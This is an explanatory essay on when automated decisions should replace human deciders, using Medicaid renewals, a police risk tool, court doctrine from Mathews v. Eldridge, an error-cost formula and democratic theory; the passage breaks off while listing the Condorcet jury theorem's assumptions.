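# Machine Accuracy and Human Participation in High-Stakes Decisions

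## The choice between machine accuracy and human participation

Governments, courts, hospitals and employers make a very large number of decisions about people, and machines now make some of those decisions more accurately than people do. An automated decision is one about a person or a public matter that a machine makes without a human judging the case. Automation removes the human decider, a person with the power to settle the case, with or without a machine's advice. The people affected may then lose the chance to explain unusual circumstances, get an answer from somebody, and hold somebody responsible. How to weigh the gain in accuracy against that loss depends a great deal on the decision.

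The renewal of public health insurance in the United States is a routine example. State agencies must periodically check whether each person on Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, still qualifies. In May 2026, 5.7 million people in Medicaid and CHIP, its companion programme for children, came up for renewal, according to the *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility Operations and Enrollment Snapshot* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency in charge of both. States renewed 48% of them "ex parte", meaning that they used information they could already get, such as wage or tax records, without asking the person for anything. Software, a caseworker or both may complete an ex parte renewal, according to the National Association of Medicaid Directors. But in Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *2025 Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies Survey* (2025),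 29 states reported that their systems completed more than half of ex parte renewals automatically. If a caseworker reread each of those files, they would probably only confirm what the wage records show, and the person would wait longer for a decision.

Going to war is a different sort of decision, because people who agree on every fact about an enemy's forces can still disagree about how many deaths an aim is worth. No file of past cases could have settled whether the United States and Israel should attack Iran, as they did on 28 February 2026. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reported that by late June both chambers of Congress had voted to direct the president to stop, the Senate by 50 to 48, and that a Reuters/Ipsos poll found only one American in four thought the war worth its costs. A later Senate measure failed by 49 to 50, according to CBS News'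 *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*. In November the administration was still pursuing the war, and many people read the Democrats' midterm victory as a mandate to end it, according to *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (Anderson, 2026).

No single policy suits every decision. Requiring a human to judge every consequential decision would send caseworkers about 2.7 million ex parte files a month. Giving each decision to the human or the machine, whichever is more accurate, would not work in the case of the war, where there is no accuracy to measure.

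### What accuracy measures

Accuracy is how often a decision matches an agreed standard of correctness. The US standards agency NIST uses an international definition, closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". Someone has to accept the values as true before anyone can count the errors. The standard may be a later outcome, such as whether a released defendant came back to court, or the legally right answer, such as whether a household's income fell below the limit.

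Some targets have a much clearer standard for judging accuracy than others. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) contrasts an eye disease with "job suitability". The disease has a clinical definition and leaves visible signs on the retina, so eye specialists' readings of the images are a defensible standard for measuring accuracy. General suitability for a job has no comparable definition, yet employers buy software to assess it. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) cites an investigation in which only one of 18 vendors of algorithmic hiring tests had published validation studies.

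When nobody can observe what an algorithm is meant to predict, developers test it against a stand-in, such as an employer's past hiring decisions. The algorithm can then be accurate about the stand-in but wrong about what people care about. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that a standard evaluation can miss this fault because it uses the same stand-in. Past decisions also limit the available evidence. A court can find out whether a defendant it released committed another crime, but not whether one it jailed would have.

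Even with a good standard, a single accuracy figure can combine very different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people come up for a benefit review, and 900 still qualify while 100 do not. If a "positive" is a finding that someone no longer qualifies, a false positive takes the benefit from someone entitled to it, and a false negative lets someone who isn't entitled to it keep it.

| | System A | System B |
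|---|---|---|
| Entitled people who lose the benefit (false positives) | 40 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Unentitled people who keep it (false negatives) | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

Both systems make 50 mistakes, but System A cuts off four times as many entitled people as System B, while System B keeps paying four times as many unentitled ones. (A system that renewed everybody without checking would be 90% accurate.) Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a cut-off, so their operators can trade one type of error for the other by moving the cut-off. Deciding how many false negatives are as bad as one false positive requires a value judgment, which formal models of the choice represent as a weight.

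In the 2010s Durham Constabulary, an English police force, built the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to help custody officers decide what to do with people after an arrest. The tool rated people high risk if it predicted a serious offence within two years, moderate risk if it predicted a lesser offence, and low risk if it predicted none. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) reports that HART classified 62.8% of people correctly across 14,882 custody events from 2013, compared with about 41% for random guessing in the same proportions. The force used "dangerous error" for rating a future offender too low and "cautious error" for rating someone too high. Before the developers built the model, they and senior police decided how much worse dangerous errors were. The finished tool made roughly two cautious errors for each dangerous one,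 and only about a third of the people it rated high risk went on to commit a serious offence.

HART is old, and its hit rate doesn't show how accurate current systems are. A better model makes fewer errors of both kinds, but as long as it makes any, somebody still has to choose the balance between them.

### Who takes part, and where

People can take part in a decision by setting the rule, deciding the individual case, being heard in their own case before the result takes effect, or reviewing the result afterwards through a court, an appeal body or an audit. Participation in the rule is the public's share in choosing the aims, limits and error trade-offs that a decision system applies. Participation in the case is an affected person's chance to be heard, get reasons and contest the result.

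In Medicaid, participation in making the rules is visibly separate from participation in individual cases. Congress passed a law in July 2025 that moves adults in the programme's expanded group to renewal every six months from January 2027 and requires many of them to show that they work or qualify for an exemption (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies*, 2026). Voters can punish or reward the representatives who made that rule, whether software or caseworkers apply it. People participate in their own cases through forms, uploaded documents and telephone calls, and this depends on someone answering the phone. In the first quarter of 2026, waits at state call centres grew in 36 states (Georgetown University Center for Children and Families, *H.R. 1 Readiness Tracker Update*, 2026).

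Having to take part can also be a burden. When a state cannot complete a renewal from the data on hand, enrollees have to act, and many do not manage to. California's renewal rate fell from 90.8% to 69.2% between the second and third quarters of 2025, while the share of its disenrolments that were procedural (due to incomplete paperwork) rose from 65.2% to 82.4%. Automatic renewal may be better for people who plainly qualify.

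A human in the loop is a person who must approve or may change the machine's output before it takes effect. An override is a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. A custody officer who disagreed with HART could override its rating of one suspect but could not change the two-to-one ratio behind all the ratings, so having an officer in the loop did not give the public a say in that ratio. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) similarly distinguishes human oversight, defined as human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, from democratic ways of governing algorithms, such as people's councils and public task forces.

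Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that most research gives little reason to think people can do the job these policies assign them. Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any human oversight it plans works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. The public would have its say before the agency used the algorithm in any case, so its influence would not depend on an official watching each one.

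Removing the official still means losing some judgment about individual cases. Statutes contain vague and conflicting aims, and judges, police officers, teachers and social workers settle much of what the text leaves open case by case, considering the person involved. With software, someone has to settle more of these questions in advance and write down the answers. If a vendor's engineers do this in private, the public has less say in the rule, but if an agency does it openly, the public may even have more. People can argue about a published cut-off more easily than about the habits of a thousand caseworkers. Neither approach helps much with unforeseen cases.

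Legitimacy, a decision-maker's moral standing to make decisions that bind people, underlies these arguments. Perceived legitimacy is whether people believe the decision-maker has that standing, and either can exist without the other. The worry about losing both kinds of participation at once is a worry about algocracy, which is rule by algorithms that limit people's ability to take part in or understand public decisions.

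### Frequency, complexity and gravity

Three properties of a decision most affect the balance between machine accuracy and human participation. Frequency is how often that kind of decision is made. Complexity is how many considerations bear on the decision and how much people disagree about the correct answer. Gravity is how severe, widespread and irreversible the consequences of a wrong decision are. Six familiar decisions rate roughly as follows on these properties.

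| Decision | Frequency | Complexity | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | Very high | Low: where was the car, and for how long? | Low; a refund mostly undoes it |
| Benefit renewal | Very high | Low where records answer the question, higher where exemptions apply | Moderate to high; an agency can restore cover but not the treatment someone missed |
| Cancer screening | Very high | Fairly low: later tests expose many of the errors | High for the patient, and a late diagnosis may be irreversible |
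| Bail | High | High: a forecast, plus a judgment about liberty and public safety | High for the defendant and for any future victim |
| Procurement award | Moderate | Moderate to high: bidders' prices are easy to compare, quality and public benefit are not | Usually moderate, spread over taxpayers and users |
| Use of nuclear weapons | Almost never | Extreme | Extreme and irreversible |

When a decision recurs thousands of times, past cases provide a record for testing a machine, and having a person consider each case is expensive. But using one system for every case exposes people to correlated errors, which affect many cases together. Brooks and colleagues found that in 44 states the eligibility system automatically closes a case on or soon after the renewal date if no renewal information has arrived. A caseworker who overlooks an envelope harms one household, but software that fails to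 register posted documents can cut off everybody who used the post. To prevent this, 38 states now flag incoming documents from any source.

How often a mistake happens also affects how grave the harm is. According to CMS figures, in May 2026 states found about 5% of the people due for renewal ineligible on the basis of a form, and removed another 15%, some 850,000 people, for procedural reasons. The figures do not include how many of those 850,000 still qualified. If even a modest share did, individually ordinary mistakes added up to a large harm.

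Bail and cancer screening decisions are both frequent and grave, but bail decisions are more complex. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious scan was a tumour, but even with a perfect forecast of who will offend, a judge would still have to decide how much risk justifies locking up someone no court has convicted. A decision's complexity can also change over time. The work requirement due in 2027 makes renewal more complex by adding exemptions, some of them medical, to a decision that used to depend largely on income.

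### From a human alone to a machine alone

Between leaving a decision wholly to people and leaving it wholly to a machine there are several intermediate arrangements:

1. A human decides alone, as a president does who orders an attack without a machine's advice.
2. A machine advises and a human decides. HART worked this way.
3. A machine proposes a result, which takes effect only when a human approves it.
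4. A machine decides, and the person affected can appeal to a human.
5. A machine decides and nobody hears an appeal.

A coming Medicaid rule shows what the fourth might look like. From January 2028, states must compare their Medicaid rolls with federal death records at least quarterly. They may treat a match as fact without trying to contact the person, but must restore coverage if the person turns out to be alive. A state that let software act on the match would be automating the decision and correcting errors only when someone complained. Recruitment software that discards applications before a recruiter reads them comes close to the fifth, because an applicant who does not know that software was involved has little basis for an appeal.

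The arrangement on paper may differ from the one in practice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. An official who approves nearly everything turns the third arrangement into something like the fifth, except that a person still signs the decisions. Many legal rules depend on this boundary. In Green's survey, 20 of the 41 policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a phrase that different laws interpret differently.

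Having people review a machine's decisions only on appeal, rather than approve each one, saves effort because they look only at disputed cases. But appeals catch only the errors that somebody notices and has a reason to contest. People who wrongly lose a benefit will often complain, so appeals can catch those errors, but they won't reveal who is wrongly keeping one. A patient wrongly cleared of cancer by a machine has no reason to object until symptoms appear, so a screening programme that relied on appeals would miss its worst mistakes unless someone also checked a sample of the negative results. An appeal after a nuclear launch would be useless because the launch could not be undone.

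## Formulas for weighing errors, costs and participation

A simple formula can show how errors, staff costs and participation trade off against each other. It is only an illustration, and the dollar figures below are invented. For one kind of decision, such as a benefit review, let:

- eH be the error rate with a human decider, who may or may not have a machine's advice
- eM be the error rate when the machine decides alone
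- L be the average loss from one error
- c be the cost of involving a human in one case
- v be the value of participation in that case, apart from any effect on accuracy

With a human, the average case costs eH × L in errors plus c in staff time, less v. Without one, it costs eM × L. Dropping the human is better when the second total is lower, which rearranges to:

(eH − eM) × L + c > v

The left-hand side is the threshold that the value of participation must reach to justify keeping the human. Suppose the human gets 6% of cases wrong and the machine 5%, an error costs $5,000, and the human's time costs $20 per case. The human's extra errors cost 1% of $5,000, or $50 per case, and adding the $20 for time gives a threshold of $70. If an error costs $500,000 instead, the threshold is $5,020.

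The value v excludes accuracy because the human error rate, eH, already includes it. When a claimant explains an odd payslip and prevents a mistake, eH falls, so adding that benefit to v would count it twice. v covers only what a hearing is worth apart from its effect on the decision, which philosophers dispute. If the human is more accurate than the machine, the formula can still favour keeping the human even if v is zero. With a human error rate of 4%, the threshold in the first example falls to minus $30.

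A single L is a simplification because some errors cost more than others. Suppose a wrongful cut-off costs $5,000 and a wrongful payment costs $1,000. System A from the earlier table makes 40 wrongful cut-offs and 10 wrongful payments in 1,000 reviews, so its errors cost an average of $210 per review. System B is equally accurate but makes 10 wrongful cut-offs and 40 wrongful payments, so its errors cost an average of $90 per review.

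### Why high stakes don't settle the matter

Both v and L are usually higher in graver decisions, because someone who could lose a home or a child has more reason to want a hearing than someone with a parking fine. The jump from $70 to $5,020 therefore doesn't by itself justify automating the gravest decisions first. The table shows what happens if participation is worth a fixed share of the loss from an error.

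| Value of participation, as a share of L | L = $5,000 (threshold $70) | L = $500,000 (threshold $5,020) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50: drop the human | $5,000: drop the human |
| 1.2% | $60: drop the human | $6,000: keep the human |
| 2% | $100: keep the human | $10,000: keep the human |

In the middle row, raising the stakes a hundredfold changes the better choice from the machine to the human. The $20 of staff time matters when an error costs $5,000 but hardly at all when it costs $500,000. At high stakes, the choice depends mainly on whether participation is worth more, as a share of the loss, than the machine's one-point advantage in accuracy. If v stayed at $60 while L rose, the machine would be the better choice by a wide margin, so the stakes alone don't determine who should make the decision.

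### Sending only some cases to a human

An agency can also decide case by case whether to use a human, rather than using one for every case or for none. It would send a case to a human when the expected reduction in loss, plus v, exceeds c. The expected reduction is the machine's chance of error in that case minus the human's, multiplied by L.

Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem in which a model may decline to answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea back to 1970, when C. K. Chow published what is now the standard rule. Under this rule, the model declines when the expected loss from answering is at least as large as the penalty for declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example in which the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining.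 The model answers "yes" if it puts the probability of yes above 80%, answers "no" if it puts it below 20%, and otherwise declines.

Chow's rule applies a fixed penalty for declining a case, regardless of who decides it next. In practice, a human decides it and is sometimes wrong. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) therefore allows the penalty for referral to include both the expert's errors and a charge for consulting the expert. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The software should refer a reading only if the cost of review plus the expected loss from the reviewer's errors is less than the expected loss from accepting the reading.

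With the numbers from the first example, review costs $20 plus 6% of $5,000, or $320. The machine should therefore refer any case in which its own chance of error is above 6.4%. Lonkar's rule has no term for participation. Adding one, v, lowers the cut-off. If v is $100, the machine should refer cases above 4.4%, and if v is more than $320, it should refer every case to a human.

A fixed human error rate is also a simplification, because people find some cases harder than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer", which trains a model to account for the strengths and weaknesses of the person who receives its referrals. The paper showed that the older approach is the special case in which that person's expected loss is constant. Its example is a model that is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would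 pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Similarly, if an official is more prejudiced against a group than the model is, referring more of that group's cases to the official would harm the group.

Referring only some cases to people can produce fewer errors than leaving every case to people or every case to an algorithm. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied photographs of the retina that doctors and an algorithm had graded for diabetic eye disease. The doctors' error rate was roughly 5.5% and the algorithm's was 4%. Dividing the images between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images but did much worse than its average on a small set, which could go to doctors. Automating the easy images also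 freed the doctors' time, so several of them could look at each hard one.

Raghu and colleagues also considered a planner who prefers human decisions, and represented this preference by multiplying the algorithm's errors by a weight, λ. In the $5,000 example, the human is worth keeping once λ exceeds 1.28, meaning that the planner treats a machine's error as more than 28% worse than a person's. λ has no effect where the algorithm makes no errors, so even a planner with a strong preference for humans would automate those cases. The value attached to the hearing itself, v, still counts when the machine is certain to be right. That makes v the appropriate term for somebody who believes that people deserve a human decision, and not just protection from machine errors.

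Referral rules also depend on knowing how likely the machine is to be wrong, and that likelihood can change. In the model in *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a system's reliability drifts, so the same confidence score comes to mean a higher risk of error. An agency that set its cut-off at 6.4% and never checked it again could automate cases it meant to refer.

The referral rule can also change the human's error rate, because it determines which cases the human sees. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three common referral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. When the methods referred about a tenth of all cases, they referred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. The researchers also asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies each as smooth or not smooth. People who saw a set heavily dominated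 by one type were less accurate than people who saw a balanced set, and their mistakes were mostly on the more common type. The researchers' best explanation is that people expect a mixture and start to doubt themselves when the same answer keeps coming up. Deciding benefit claims is very different from sorting galaxies, but an agency that measures its caseworkers' accuracy on ordinary files shouldn't assume that they will do as well on the files a machine sends them.

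If a team has the staff to review only a fixed number of cases and wants as many correct answers as possible, it should take those the model scores closest to 50%, according to *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026). This is a sensible way to find errors, but it distributes hearings poorly because a claimant with an unusual story may get a score that is wrong but far from 50%, and so never reach a human reviewer. Letting people ask for a human would work better, since those who value a hearing most are more likely to request one, although people who struggle with forms may not.

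### What frequency changes

Frequency cannot by itself change the formula's answer, because it multiplies every term, including cost. At $20 a case, human review of the 2.7 million Medicaid renewals that states complete from existing records each month would cost $54 million a month, but the other terms would grow in the same proportion. If a hearing is worth more than $70 in one case, it is worth more than $70 in each of a million similar ones.

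Fixed costs do change the answer. Suppose v is $40, so automation gains $30 a case, but building and testing the system costs $3 million. The agency breaks even after 100,000 cases. An office with that many cases a year should automate, while one with 500 a year would need 200 years to recover its money.

Frequent decisions also provide evidence about how often a machine is wrong. If its true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is approximately 3/n, so n error-free cases give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 error-free cases.

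Thirty thousand cases is about 1% of one month's automatic Medicaid renewals, but a century's worth of a decision made 300 times a year. After a dozen decisions of a very rare kind, all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 22%. Some of the gravest decisions in government are also among the rarest, so a good record on them proves very little. To tell a decider with a 6% error rate from one with a 5% rate, with the usual statistical safeguards, an agency would need to test each on roughly 8,000 separate cases.

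The 3/n bound assumes that errors are independent, that somebody would notice them, and that future cases will resemble past ones. Independence is the least safe of these assumptions when one system decides every case. Consider 100,000 decisions with a 5% error rate. The expected number of errors is 5,000 whether or not they are related, but the spread around that number is very different. If ρ is the correlation between errors in any two cases, the standard deviation of the total is the square root of:

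n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The standard deviation of the yearly number of errors is about 69 if errors are independent, but about 2,180 if their correlation is just 0.01. A year two standard deviations above the average of 5,000 would then have about 9,360 errors instead of 5,140.

People's errors are correlated too, since caseworkers share training and manuals. But if 1,000 caseworkers handle 100 cases each, and errors are correlated at 0.01 only among cases with the same caseworker, the standard deviation of the number of errors is only about 97. A flaw in a shared rule can affect every case. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, raised debts against welfare recipients using one faulty method of averaging income.

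If every error did the same harm, this clustering would not affect the formula, since the average number of errors stays the same. But errors that arrive together may each do more harm. An appeals office with staff for 5,500 mistakes a year could handle 5,140, but 9,360 would create a backlog and leave people without money for longer. Clustering also weakens the evidence from testing. At a correlation of 0.01, 30,000 cases measure the average error rate about as precisely as 100 independent ones would.

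In *Assessing Automated Administration*, the legal scholars Coglianese and Lai (2022) point out that a shared algorithm may be easier to correct than the habits of a large workforce. One repair can fix every future case, if somebody finds the fault.

Errors can also cause further errors, as when an AI agent (a program that carries out a series of actions) builds each step on the last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models how many of an agent's actions a person should approve. If errors don't spread and all actions carry the same risk, it is best to review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and otherwise to review none. If errors spread through later unreviewed actions, reviewing only some of the actions can be best. In one example, where the harm per action is a third of the review cost, the best share to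 review is about a fifth. That share depends on an assumed rate of spread, but the model shows why even low-risk decisions may justify some human checks.

### When faster decisions become more decisions

The formula assumes that a human and a machine make the same number of decisions. In practice, the number tends to grow when each decision is cheap. *Decision Time* (Susser, 2022) argues that the speed of automated decisions matters morally, and distinguishes how long a decision takes, when it comes, how often it recurs, and how people experience each of these. In that paper, "how often" refers to repeated decisions about the same person, whereas frequency in the formulas above is the total number of decisions across everybody.

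For some purposes, constant checking only makes detection more precise. For example, an ankle monitor that reports its position more often detects sooner that someone has left home. Susser contrasts this with assessments of a person's behavior over time, such as creditworthiness. Lenders once expected a credit score to change about once a month, but bureaus can now adjust it continually. Susser argues that when every missed payment is recorded immediately, people have less time to notice and correct their mistakes.

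A machine with a lower error rate per decision than a human doesn't guarantee fewer errors per person, because the machine may judge each person more often. A human who judges someone monthly with a 6% error rate makes an average of 0.72 errors about that person a year, while a machine that judges the same person daily with a 5% error rate makes about 18. These totals are not directly comparable, since many of the daily errors may be trivial or quickly reversed.

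Faster decisions can also move costs instead of removing them. Susser describes social media companies that automated the moderation of posts and then, after users demanded a right to contest decisions, had to build slow and expensive appeals processes. In the formula, c should be the saving left after such costs. If automation saves $20 a case but leads an extra 4% of people to appeal, at $300 an appeal, the net saving is $8 a case, and the threshold falls from $70 to $58.

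### The balance in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

American constitutional law has used a similar balance since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which concerned how much of a hearing the government owes someone before it stops a benefit. Eldridge had received disability payments since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that it thought his disability had ended. He disputed part of this in writing, and the agency stopped the payments. He was entitled to a hearing afterwards but argued that the Constitution required one first.

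The Court weighed three factors:

1. The private interest that the decision affects.
2. The risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of further safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

These correspond roughly to L, the difference in error rates, and c. The Court ruled against Eldridge. On the first factor, it reasoned that disabled workers were probably less needy than welfare recipients, who it had earlier held were entitled to a full hearing before their payments stopped. On the second, it thought a hearing would add little because most cases depended on written medical reports. On the third, it expected almost everyone to demand a hearing if benefits continued until it took place.

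The parties disagreed about the error rate. Of the decisions appealed as far as a hearing, 58.6% were overturned. As a share of all benefit denials, the figure was 12.2%, or 3.3% excluding mistakes the agency corrected at an earlier, quicker stage. Claimants could also submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not always mean that the first decision was wrong on the evidence then available. The Court treated the figures as relevant but not controlling. Anyone estimating eH today would face the same difficulty, and reversal rates also miss errors in cases that are never appealed.

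Justice Brennan's dissent concerned the loss, L. The majority set its rules by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", and on average a disabled worker might have other income. Brennan pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and were all sleeping in one bed. Back pay couldn't undo that, even if Eldridge eventually won. A procedure justified by the average L can be disastrous for people whose losses are far above average, and officials may not know in advance who they are.

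None of the three factors is v. Under them, a hearing counts for preventing mistakes but not for the claimant's interest in speaking to the person who decides. Elsewhere in the opinion, the Court called the right to a hearing before a grievous loss "a principle basic to our society" and noted that it had consistently required some form of hearing before anyone finally loses a property interest. The balancing in *Mathews* determined when Eldridge would get his hearing and what came before it, not whether he would get one.

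### A checklist in place of a formula

*A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, Coglianese's report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, applies the *Mathews* factors to the choice between people and machines. The affected person's stake is the same whoever decides, and a machine is usually cheaper, so the test nearly reduces to which is more accurate. Coglianese considers that too narrow. If v is zero, the formula in this section likewise always favors a machine that is cheaper and more accurate.

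A full cost-benefit analysis would include everything else, but Coglianese doubts that officials can express it all in money. If a system is more accurate overall but makes more errors against a racial group with a history of discrimination, subtracting the unfairness from the savings may be neither meaningful nor justifiable. Coglianese prefers a multi-factor analysis, in which officials rate the human process and the machine on each criterion in a list, perhaps with a simple plus or minus, and then compare the two overall.

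Before any comparison, the task must meet certain preconditions at least roughly:

- **A clear goal.** Developers must be able to state mathematically what the system should achieve, including how much accuracy to give up for fairness.
- **Enough data.** There must be many similar past cases. X-rays of miners applying for black lung benefits would qualify more easily than asylum claims, where a "well-founded fear" of persecution can arise from all sorts of circumstances.
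- **Data that fit the cases to come.** A system trained in a stable economy may fail in a pandemic. Human judgment may fail then too, so the test is which of them copes better.
- **Adequate resources.** Coglianese and Lai add this one: the agency needs the money, expertise and computing capacity to build, test and oversee the system.

The first two preconditions largely exclude complex and infrequent decisions. The formula applies only where these preconditions are met, because eH and eM have no values for a decision such as going to war.

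If a task passes, officials compare how well each process does the job, how it affects its users, and how it affects everyone else. Coglianese and Lai note that a postal service might accept a few more missorted letters in return for much cheaper sorting, but nobody should make that trade when spotting safety risks on offshore oil rigs. The machine only has to be better than the existing process, so an automated chat service with obvious faults may still be an improvement if the alternative is waiting hours on the phone. Coglianese recommends running the system alongside human deciders before relying on it, and evaluating it soon after the switch, while the agency still has staff who know how to do the work.

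Officials should also expect more controversy and litigation as the stakes rise and as the machine takes over more of the decision. Yet Coglianese argues that high stakes can be a reason to use a machine, because better performance matters most there. This argument is right about L but leaves out the rise in v.

The checklist handles values that have no common unit better than the formula does, but its table of pluses and minuses does not determine a decision. Two officials could agree on every rating and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether speed matters more than a hearing, and the public might never learn why. The checklist also has no separate criterion for participation. The closest is whether users feel that the system has served them well, but someone can be content with a quick payment without having had any say. An agency that adopted the checklist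 could add the opportunity for a hearing as a separate criterion and publish the reasons for its final choice.

### Can participation have a price?

Many people will object to v itself. Hearings have no market price, and asking people what they would pay for one would give poor answers, since someone about to lose a benefit can offer less than a company contesting a tax bill but may need the hearing more. And if people have a right to a hearing, the government shouldn't take it away whenever it becomes too expensive. Coglianese's doubts about measuring efficiency and racial fairness in the same units also apply here.

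The usual reply is that every existing procedure already limits participation, partly to save money. The Supreme Court said in *Mathews* that the cost of a safeguard may at some point outweigh its benefit, and that money spent on protecting people who turn out not to qualify may leave less for those who do. Susser gives the example of the right to a speedy trial, which limits how long a court can take even if it has to exclude relevant information. Appeals have deadlines and hearings have time limits. All of these limits would be indefensible if participation could never be traded off against anything else.

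Such limits imply a rough value for participation. Suppose an agency refuses to offer an oral hearing that would cost $300 and reduce the error rate by one percentage point, where an error costs $5,000. The hearing would prevent $50 of expected loss, so by refusing it the agency has valued participation at less than $250. Officials routinely make such choices without calculating this value.

This reply shows that v is not infinite, but not that the existing limits are right. A legislature may have underfunded hearings for years, in which case the implied $250 would reflect its neglect rather than what hearings are worth. Showing that something can be limited also does not show that it can acceptably be abolished. A court that gives each side 20 minutes rations its time but still lets both sides speak. Similarly, the Court in *Mathews* allowed the government to postpone the full hearing on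 the understanding that it would still take place.

A reasonable way to combine the two positions is to guarantee everyone who faces a serious loss a hearing before a person at some stage. The agency would then use the formula only to decide whether the hearing comes before or after the decision takes effect, and which cases a person reviews without a request. It wouldn't need an exact figure for v, because it could publish the threshold and ask whether a hearing is worth at least that much. Many people would find $70 a modest price for a hearing before a family loses its income, but too much for a hearing about a parking fine. They might well disagree about $5,020, and that disagreement belongs in a public debate about the rule.

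Treatment can be just as unequal when the value is left unstated. Susser cites a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* investigation from which Facebook's users learned that the company moderated famous people's posts differently. Ordinary users' posts went through a fast process that wrongly removed a significant number of them, while politicians' and celebrities' posts got an extra review by better-trained staff before any were removed. Facebook had, in effect, set a higher v for famous people.

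## Arguments over whether better decisions can replace a say

The formula in the previous section depends on v, the value of participation apart from accuracy, but gives no way to calculate it. Philosophers of democracy have long debated whether v is above zero, usually with voters and experts in mind rather than machines. Some think a say is valuable only to the extent that it improves decisions, while others think a government owes people a say even when it doesn't improve them.

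### Results or an equal say

Instrumentalists judge a procedure by its results. The philosopher Richard Arneson holds that democracy deserves support only where it produces better results than the feasible alternatives, and that nobody has a basic right to a share of power over other people. Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that it is presumptively unjust to take people's liberty or property, or badly damage their prospects, through an incompetent decision. He thinks people living under ill-informed voters have a serious complaint, similar to that of a defendant whose jury ignored the evidence. He therefore takes seriously the idea of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable.

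If machines decide better, both arguments favor letting them decide. But "better" has to cover all the results, including public resentment and the loss of staff who know how to do the work. An instrumentalist might keep people involved for those reasons, though only until the overall results favored the machine.

Thomas Christiano and Niko Kolodny think that an equal say matters in itself. Christiano starts from the premises that people disagree about what justice requires, understand their own interests better than other people's, and tend to favor their own. He argues that an equal say therefore lets everyone see that the government treats them as equals, whereas giving power to the wise would publicly mark everyone else's judgment as worth less. Kolodny argues that if some people can rule others, the others have inferior standing, and that an equal opportunity to influence decisions prevents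 this.

On Christiano's view, people lose something when a machine takes over, however good its decisions are. Kolodny's view is harder to apply because a computer isn't anybody's social superior, and some people might mind its rulings less than a neighbor's. But somebody owns the computer, chooses its aims and can switch it off. If those people don't answer equally to everyone, the inferiority that worries Kolodny returns.

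Both views are mainly about participation in setting the rule. Hardly anybody thinks the public should vote on whether one family keeps its Medicaid, and people can have an equal say over the income limit even if software applies it. Anyone who wants a human to judge each case needs another argument for it.

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* defends a mixed position, in which both results and procedure matter, by pointing to the odd conclusions of the pure positions. If only results mattered, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. If only procedure mattered, a clearly disastrous decision would be acceptable as long as everyone had taken part and been treated with respect. Anyone who holds a mixed view has to weigh results against procedure, so the size of the machine's advantage matters. The formula represents such a view, with v above zero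 but finite.

### When a crowd beats an expert

Participation can also make decisions more accurate, which even an instrumentalist would welcome. The classic demonstration is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter has the same chance of being right. The chance that the majority is right is the sum of the chances of every result in which more than half are right. For three voters who are each right 51% of the time, either all three are right or exactly two are:

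0.51³ + 3 × 0.51² × 0.49 ≈ 51.5%

Three voters are barely better than one, but the advantage grows with the size of the group.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 51% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

The expected margin of correct votes over half grows in proportion to the number of voters, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. With 10,001 voters, the expected number of correct votes is about 100 more than half, and the standard deviation is about 50. The majority is wrong only if the number of correct votes falls about two standard deviations below what is expected.

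The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- One of the two answers is correct, whatever the voters think.
- Each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. The right-hand column shows what happens otherwise.
- Voters' errors are independent.
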